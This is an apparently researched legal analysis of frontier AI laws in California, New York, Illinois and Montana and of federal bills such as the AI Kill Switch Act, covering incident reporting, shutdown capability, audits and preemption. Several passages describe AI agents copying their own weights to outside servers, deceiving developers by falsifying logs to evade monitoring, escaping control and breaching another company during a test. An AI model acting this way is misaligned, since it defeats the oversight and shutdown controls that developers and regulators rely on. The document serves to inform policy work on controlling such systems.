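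When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. These confidential summaries give the state some information about unreleased models.

SB 53 does not specify any tests or require any particular result. If a developer found that its model could guide a chemist through making a nerve agent, SB 1047 would have required it to withhold the model as long as an unreasonable risk remained. Under SB 53, the developer could release the model if its own framework allowed that and it published a summary of its findings. It could redact the dangerous details from the summary to protect public safety.

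### Which incidents count

The three laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

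A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A cyberattack in which a hacker directed the model through each step would probably not meet the last condition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

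Loss of control therefore counts as an incident in its own right only if someone is hurt. Deception can count even if no one is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the agent that copied its own weights to an outside server. The newer laws would require a report only if the agent had also deceived the company, for instance by falsifying its activity logs, and the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report a critical safety incident until the theft led to an injury or catastrophic harm.

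California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is the one Anthropic requested for SB 1047 in 2024. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

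That shorter deadline applies to a "critical safety incident", and loss of control counts as one only after someone has been hurt. Read literally, the laws do not require a warning about an agent that has escaped its developer's control and is about to hurt someone for the first time, unless it has also deceived the developer. A court might read the clause more broadly, and few companies would want to test the literal reading in court.

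The agencies that receive the reports must review them and can pass them to other parts of government, but get no power to tell a developer what to do next.

### When a framework could require a shutdown

SB 1047 would have required developers to state when they would shut a model down. SB 53 has no such requirement, and a developer's framework only has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

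A developer may still include a shutdown promise in its framework. If the developer kept a model running after the framework required a shutdown, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could remove a shutdown condition up to 30 days before disclosing or explaining the change.

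### From reasonable care to disclosure

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. It mentions "due care" only in its findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking it. The New York act contains almost the same sentence. Neither passage creates a duty that the Attorney General could enforce.

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto influenced this change. In SB 53's findings, the legislature credited the group with "sound principles" and cited its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as evidence that models were gaining abilities that might pose catastrophic risks. The legislature favoured targeted rules that balance benefits against material risks, and expected public information, whistleblower protection and incident reporting to give policymakers better evidence. It found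 that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently, so reporting needed to be mandatory.

Disclosure has a practical advantage in a field with few settled standards. A law that requires a company to describe its precautions and follow them avoids Lofgren's and Anthropic's objections to SB 1047 on this point. Outsiders can also compare the documents that companies publish, and a company may be embarrassed to publish a weak framework.

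Under California's law, a developer gains more from wording its framework cautiously than from testing its models cautiously. Suppose two developers release models with the same dangerous ability. If one had promised in its framework to hold back any such model, it has broken the law, while the other, which had promised only to weigh the risks and benefits, probably has not. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have applied to both. New York's wording is a little stricter than California's, since a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

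SB 53's penalties are smaller than those in SB 1047 but easier to impose. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53. The new maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. But SB 53, unlike SB 1047, allows a penalty for a missing report or a broken promise even if nobody was in danger.

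SB 53 mentions injunctions against developers only in cases brought by employees. The Attorney General might seek one under California's general law on unfair business practices, but would have to identify something unlawful, and running a dangerous model does not by itself breach SB 53.

A hospital harmed by an AI agent cannot sue under any of the three acts. All three leave existing law in place, so the hospital could still sue for negligence, and it might use the developer's published framework to show what precautions the company had thought necessary.

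California's act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and gives them a right to sue. If one of these employees shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois adopted much of this protection, but its act does not allow private lawsuits. New York's final text has no such protection.

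### The release ban that New York removed

New York's legislature first passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, banned deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version that both chambers passed in June, Senate bill 6953-B (2025), kept the ban.

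Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a second law that changes the first. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original provisions and replaced them with those set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

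| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to put appropriate safeguards in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees | Yes | No | No |
| Theft or escape of weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk | Reportable if it showed an increased risk | Reportable mainly if it results in death or injury |
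| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | 5%, then 15%, of the developer's total computing costs for frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a developer that had spent $1 billion training frontier models, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

No version required a shutdown capability. But the version that passed in June counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, and it let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation. As under SB 1047, a court could then have ordered a company to stop running a dangerous model. The final act removed both the ban on deploying dangerous models and the clause on court orders.

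The June version became law on 19 December and was to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March. On paper, New York therefore seems to have banned the release of dangerous frontier models for eight days, until the amendment postponed the act to January 2027.

The June version also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the final act has no equivalent clause. The clause dealt with part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because a distilled model can have much of the original's ability at a fraction of the price.

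The amendment did bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement, which names the developer's owners and gives three contacts for official inquiries. This resembles a licence, but the act does not let the state refuse a statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. The contacts may be more useful than the fine, because an official trying to have a model stopped would know whom to call.

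A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the statements and incident reports. It can also write rules, a power Pozza and colleagues include among the act's detailed enforcement and reporting arrangements. The office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly ask developers to explain how they would shut a model down, but a rule requiring them to build a way to do so would be much harder to justify under a power to require information.

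### Outside auditors

Illinois revived SB 1047's requirement for independent audits, which California and New York had left out of their laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act applies from January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

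The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

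The audit checks whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. If the developer promised a working shutdown procedure in its framework, a good auditor would ask for evidence that it works. Without that promise, the auditor would have no shutdown commitment to check, even if leaving it out was dangerous. A developer that skips the audit risks the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

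California took a different approach in September 2026. Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 the same day. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. An earlier draft of AB 1405, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, banned conflicts of interest and made the Government Operations Agency responsible for handling reports of misconduct.

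The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described that bill as setting minimum standards for audits carried out under other state statutes, and SB 53 does not require any audits. On that description, the two laws regulate auditors without requiring a frontier developer to hire one.

In a negligence case, a developer could still offer a favourable assessment as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could use one that had warned of the fault. The value of either would depend on what the assessor had examined, since a check of the developer's documents would show little about whether it could stop a runaway agent.

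### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

After the veto, Montana's legislature came closest to enacting a shutdown requirement, in Senator Daniel Zolnikov's Right to Compute Act. The act's main purpose is to restrict the state's power to interfere with people's use of computing, but the bill also contained a section on critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

That section of the Montana bill would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the infrastructure to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer would have had to consider, as appropriate, whether a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a condition very similar to the one in SB 1047. The deployer would also have had to review and test its risk management policy every year.

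This duty would have avoided a weakness of SB 1047, whose shutdown capability depended on the developer controlling each copy. A Montana electricity company could disconnect an AI system from its switches whether the model was hosted by a developer or downloaded from the internet. However, human control would not always have been enough. The island, for example, needed an automatic fallback.

Montana legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the bill passed. In the title of an amended draft, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), "a risk management policy" replaces "shutdown capabilities". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that the amendment deleted the requirement to be able to disable the system. Some summaries are out of date. For example, Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which dates the governor's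 signature to 16 April 2025, still lists the bill as requiring shutdowns.

*Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the enacted section of the Montana Code Annotated, requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after putting the system into use. The policy must consider guidance such as the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. That framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A deployer such as an electricity company must consider this advice, but the section does not expressly require it to install a shutdown switch.

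## Other federal bills on testing, liability and state law

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, US senators introduced two AI safety bills, one on federal testing and one on product liability. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the liability bill with Hawley. In 2026, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers frontier models generally, and a bill on AI bought by the Department of Defense. None of the four bills would require developers of frontier models to keep a shutdown capability, but the FRONTIER Act would let the government order a shutdown.

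| Bill | Main subject | Power to halt a model | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Federal testing before release | None over a running model; bans release by developers that do not take part | Senate Commerce, since September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Product liability | A court could issue an injunction after harm | Senate Judiciary, since September 2025 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Military use of AI | The military could stop its own use | Senate Armed Services, since June 2026 |
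| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | The commerce secretary could suspend training, release or internal use | House Energy and Commerce, and Science, since July 2026 |

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* showed no progress on either 2025 bill as of June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed no progress on the FRONTIER Act as of September.

### Federal testing without a pass mark

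The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no cost or revenue test, so a laboratory with no sales would have the same duties as Google. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Every developer would have to take part and give the department what it needed, which could include code, training data and weights.

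A developer that refused could not sell access to its system or publish the weights. It would also face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Thirty days of refusal would cost at least $30 million, whereas SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation.

The department's testers would try to make each system misbehave and would report the risks to its developer. But the bill sets no standard that a system has to meet. A developer that cooperated with the testing could release its model immediately afterward, even if the tests showed that the model could guide a chemist through making a nerve agent.

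Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme mainly to inform Congress. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill gives no one the power to order that a running model be shut down. It might still put pressure on a developer that stopped cooperating after release, because its definition of "deploy" includes providing access to a system. If a court treated each day of hosted service as deployment, the fines could lead the developer to withdraw the model.

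### How the bill defines loss of control

Under section 3(12), a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
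- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last item in the definition requires harm. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. This breadth matters little in a testing programme, which can record trivial failures alongside serious ones. But the definition would be unworkable as the trigger for a shutdown order, because almost every model would meet it.

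The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower trigger than the Risk Evaluation Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The Risk Evaluation Act's definition has neither limit. That definition would probably cover the agent that breached Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, because breaking into another company was presumably beyond the agent's intended scope.

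Under the Risk Evaluation Act, developers do not have to report real incidents, and a loss of control has no automatic legal consequence. The Act's definition of loss of control mainly determines what the department tests for. A mistake in H.R. 9917's definition would matter more, because it could let officials stop a harmless product or prevent them from stopping a dangerous one.

### Suing over a defective AI product

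Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would apply product liability law to AI systems of any size. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures their child, in a statement from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. Someone harmed by an AI system could win a case against the developer by proving that the harm resulted from any of these:

- a failure to take reasonable care in designing the system;
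- a failure to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- a system that did not match an express promise by the developer;
- a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

Liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect would be strict.

The bill does not mention a shutdown capability, but a product's lack of one could help a claimant. In a design case, the claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A patient injured by an agent that nobody could stop might argue that an agent with a working stop function was such a design.

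A product that breaks an applicable safety law would also count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. If Congress also required a shutdown switch, a missing switch could establish the defect, though the patient would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury. A developer that obeyed the safety law could still be held liable.

Under section 301, a court could issue an injunction ordering a developer to stop offering a dangerous product. But unlike SB 1047's final text, the liability sections apply only after harm has occurred.

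The bill lets individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers sue. It is unclear whether the hospital whose records an AI agent deleted could sue. The liability sections' titles refer to harm to a "business", but section 301 mentions only individuals and does not use the bill's wider term, "person", which includes corporations.

The AI LEAD Act also covers some copies that no developer can stop. If the insurer in the earlier example had downloaded its model from a foreign laboratory beyond the reach of American courts, the insurer could be liable as if it were the developer. That would give it a financial reason to switch off a dangerous copy. Foreign developers would also need an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and the US Attorney General could seek an injunction against any that deployed a product without one.

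The bill applies to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. A commentary in the National Law Review warned that this raises questions of fairness and due process. The concern is strongest for strict liability, because a careful developer could owe damages for a model it designed under different rules and can no longer change.

### Incidents at military contractors

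Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June. It would require companies that supply frontier models to the Department of Defense to report incidents under their contracts. The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier, so the bill does not depend on a computing threshold.

Contractors would have 72 hours to report the theft of weights, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would also have to report a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, even if the attempt failed. The state laws generally would not treat such an attempt as a reportable incident.

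Contractors would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception and unauthorised autonomous action. These duties cover models the contractor has developed, including those it has not sold to the department. A contractor might therefore have to report an unreleased model that escaped a test environment. The department would have to inform the congressional armed services committees within seven days of receiving the first report.

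The bill would also require a senior official, before approving military AI for uses such as lethal targeting, to ensure, as appropriate, that trained operators had clear procedures for deactivating it and a fallback if it failed. The people responsible would need the "authority and practical ability" to stop using it. These requirements resemble Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which also focuses on the user's own system.

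### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has three levels of duties. Each level adds to the one before it:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
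| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety practices |

The spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws. A laboratory that earned $20 million a year and spent $1 billion on AI over three years would be a large developer under this bill but not under SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents than the state laws do. They would have to report theft of weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. A developer would therefore have 72 hours to report an incident like that of the agent that copied its own weights to an outside server. The bill does not define loss of control, so developers would need guidance on less obvious cases.

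The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework was adequate, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It would report to the Department of Commerce at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

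These organisations would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. The immunity might be needed to persuade enough firms to accept the work, but it would also give assessors less reason to be careful. The main safeguard would be the department's power to revoke their licences.

Officials would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California's law does not provide for. They could plausibly require a developer to explain how it would stop a model during an incident. But they could not lower the thresholds for coverage, only raise them, so Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models would apply to this bill too.

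### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every frontier developer, including one with no revenue. The bill sets the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as the state laws, so deleting one hospital's records would not meet it.

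The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist or be approaching, but the disaster may be years away. A court might require the disaster to be close, since the power is for emergencies. Without that limit, the secretary could use the power against many models that have dangerous abilities but have not yet hurt anyone.

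The secretary would start with a provisional order. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if there was no time. If each stage took as long as the bill allows, the timetable would be:

- Day 0: the secretary serves the order, which takes effect immediately.
- Day 10: the developer's deadline for requesting a hearing.
- Day 40: the secretary's deadline for a decision after the hearing.
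- Day 45: the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- Day 135: the final order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

The secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but could choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. A developer could lose its main product for 45 days, see the order lapse and never get an ordinary court ruling on whether it was lawful. The secretary could not repeat the order unless the facts were materially different.

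An order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly helped it continue, such as a cloud company running the model on its behalf. It would also cover modified versions of the model. The insurer running its own downloaded copy could probably keep using it, unless it was working with the developer.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. These penalties would encourage developers to build a shutdown capability before an emergency, but the bill would not require them to.

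Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It could therefore conflict with H.R. 9917 if Congress passed both. Homeland Security could argue that its order responded to an incident that had already happened, but the developer could answer that the order's real purpose was to prevent a catastrophe. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating how the two powers interact.

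### Which state laws the bill would displace

Section 9 would preempt, or override, state law by stopping states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The summary from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

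Ordinary negligence law would still apply, as would rules for deployers, protections for children and states' rules for their own use of AI. A state could probably still require developers to keep a shutdown capability, because that duty falls outside the three areas, but it could not require them to publish the conditions for using it.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules covers developers of any size, but its own duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not require the developer of the $20 million biology model discussed earlier to publish its safety tests, and the federal bill would not require it either.

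Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a three-year limit on state laws in June, in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the former congressman Brad Carson said the draft would turn a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, into a "federal ceiling" that stops them from going further.

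On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Under a federal floor, some state rules would be easy to compare with the federal ones. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline. Audit rules are harder to compare because Illinois selects companies by revenue, while the FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $500 million on AI in three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. Illinois's rule is therefore stricter for that company but looser for others, so someone would have to decide whether it counts as more protective.

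### The dispute over preemption

The Senate rejected a broader limit on state AI laws in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, President Trump directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

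The order did not itself repeal any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to do so. Representative Lieu's office likewise said that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts state laws. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, though a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

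The administration has also used political pressure. In February 2026, it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In March, as part of a legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

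Lieu has said that federal rules could preempt state rules once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter rules. He is drafting a separate bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, audits and disclosure.

Technology companies want one set of rules nationwide. Their trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, so it is weak evidence for preempting safety laws in particular.

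CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Complying with that many laws is a burden for a company that sells many kinds of AI products across the country. But the case for a single rule is weaker for frontier safety than for AI products in general, because the three state laws that the FRONTIER Act targets share most of their definitions, and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

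At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that companies wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake. He gave the example of conflicting state rules on checking users' ages. The FRONTIER Act would not settle that conflict, because it preserves state laws protecting minors. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

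Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed broad preemption but accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He also objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, so states would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

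## How the federal AI Kill Switch Act would work

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep a shutdown capability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue a shutdown order after a covered incident. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that defends computer networks.

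The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July 2026, ten days before he introduced the bill. Congress's record of the introduced version has the same long title, and PolicyRisk, a website that tracks bills, lists the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties for it. The two versions could still differ by a few words, which would matter because some of the bill's gaps depend on a single phrase.

### Which companies would have to comply

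A company would be a "covered entity" if it met all three of these conditions:

- it operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one;
- it makes that technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year.

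A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary. The draft does not specify which date's prices apply, so a developer could argue that its model is no longer covered because prices have fallen. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using prices at the start of training.

The draft also refers to the computing power used to develop a system, whereas SB 1047 counted only the computing power used to train it. A developer that spent $60 million on its final training run and $50 million on the experiments leading up to it might therefore exceed the threshold.

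The first condition could cover a cloud company that runs another developer's model. If the company earned $600 million by selling access to that model, it would need its own way to stop the model. Under SB 1047, the requirement would have depended on whether the original developer controlled the copy. The federal bill is harder to apply to a software company whose product sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. That company might operate a system that incorporates the technology, but it could only cut off its own customers, and the model would keep running.

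### New, unreleased and open-weight models

Suppose a developer starts selling a new model on 1 March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by the end of the year. If "such technology" means that particular model, the developer has no shutdown duty for it until 1 January 2028, ten months after release, because the model earned nothing in 2026. If the developer replaces the model before then, the duty never applies to it.

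The better reading is that a company that earned $500 million from an older model in 2026 would already be a covered entity, so its duties would extend to the new model from the first day. The draft requires a covered entity to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and whether a technology is covered depends only on its computing cost. Congress could remove the ambiguity by counting revenue from all of a company's covered technologies together.

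The same reading might also cover an unreleased model. Under the draft, the test of whether AI is offered to third parties applies to the company and not to each of its systems. A company that already sells a qualifying model could therefore owe the same duty for one it uses only internally. A laboratory that has released nothing would have no duties, even if its model were highly capable. However, Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, and Congressman Ted Lieu presented the bill as a response to "deployed" models that go rogue.

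A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the bill, because a download is not a hosted service and free weights bring in no revenue by themselves. If a cloud company hosted the open-weight model and earned $500 million from it, the bill would cover the cloud company. It would not cover an insurer that runs a copy in its own building to sort claims, because the insurer does not offer the model to anyone else.

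Some developers publish a model's weights and also sell hosted access to it. They could stop their own servers, but the draft requires the ability to "shut down such technology" and doesn't limit this to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did. Taken literally, the draft would require the developer to be able to stop the insurer's copy too, which is impossible. The Secretary would presumably limit the duty to copies the developer runs. Until a rule made that clear, a cautious developer might stop publishing weights, which is what critics feared from the first version of SB 1047.

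### What the yearly rules could change

The Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each update would have to take into account the cost to small businesses, the systems' capabilities, how companies deploy them and how they make the weights available. The Secretary would also have to consider the need to cover organisations that might advance AI capabilities in national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

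This lets the Secretary address Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models. A rule could lower the computing threshold for models trained on biological data, but the $20 million model discussed earlier would still not be covered unless its developer also met the revenue test or the rule changed that test. A company might argue in court that a power to "update" a definition lets the Secretary adjust the figures but not drop a test.

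The Secretary could also narrow the definitions. The draft sets no minimum coverage, so an administration opposed to the law could raise the thresholds until few companies had to comply. The rules could not remove the exemption for organisations that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. They also could not alter the definition of a covered incident, which only Congress could change.

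If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the first definitions and the rule on shutdown capability would both be due by 31 March 2027. Three months is very little time for a federal agency to propose a technical rule, take comments and finish it. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a system would not be due until 29 June, so companies might have to build their switches before it had explained how.

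The power to issue shutdown orders does not depend on these rules. The Secretary could use it from the day the bill became law, even against a company that was not yet required to be able to carry out an order.

### The four capabilities a company must have

Under subsection (b)(1), the Secretary must require each covered entity to maintain the technical capability to:

1. stop inference, so that the system produces no more outputs;
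2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
4. shut down the technology.

The risk in the third item can be a covered incident, a breach of any law, or a breach of the company's terms of service. For example, the company would have to be able to suspend a user who sends spam. It would have to suspend them only if the Secretary ordered it to, and the Secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident.

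The draft does not define "shut down". Courts usually assume that separate items in a list mean different things, so the fourth capability should involve more than stopping inference and closing accounts. It might include switching off the programs around a model that store an agent's memory, start its scheduled tasks and connect it to other computers. It cannot include deleting the weights, because a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve them.

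The list also omits training, which SB 1047 expressly included in a full shutdown. Under H.R. 9917, a company could close its public service and argue that it may continue training the same model. However, in reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model has to run to attempt the tasks it learns from, so an order to stop all inference could halt that training too. The order would not affect training on existing text in the same way.

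The draft sets no time limit for any of these actions. It also does not require the company to practise them or to write down when it would use them, as SB 1047's protocol would have done. The Secretary might add a time limit or regular drills by rule.

### Throttling is optional

Many public descriptions of the bill include a fifth capability, slowing a system down. Lieu's announcement listed the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system among the bill's requirements. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* use almost the same words. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds that companies would have to be able to reduce a system's computing power and disable individual capabilities.

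The draft does not require any of this. Subsection (b)(2) only tells the Secretary to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of measures that match the severity and immediacy of a risk. The measures are:

- throttling or otherwise changing the speed of inference, users' access or the computing power allocated to the system;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
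- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

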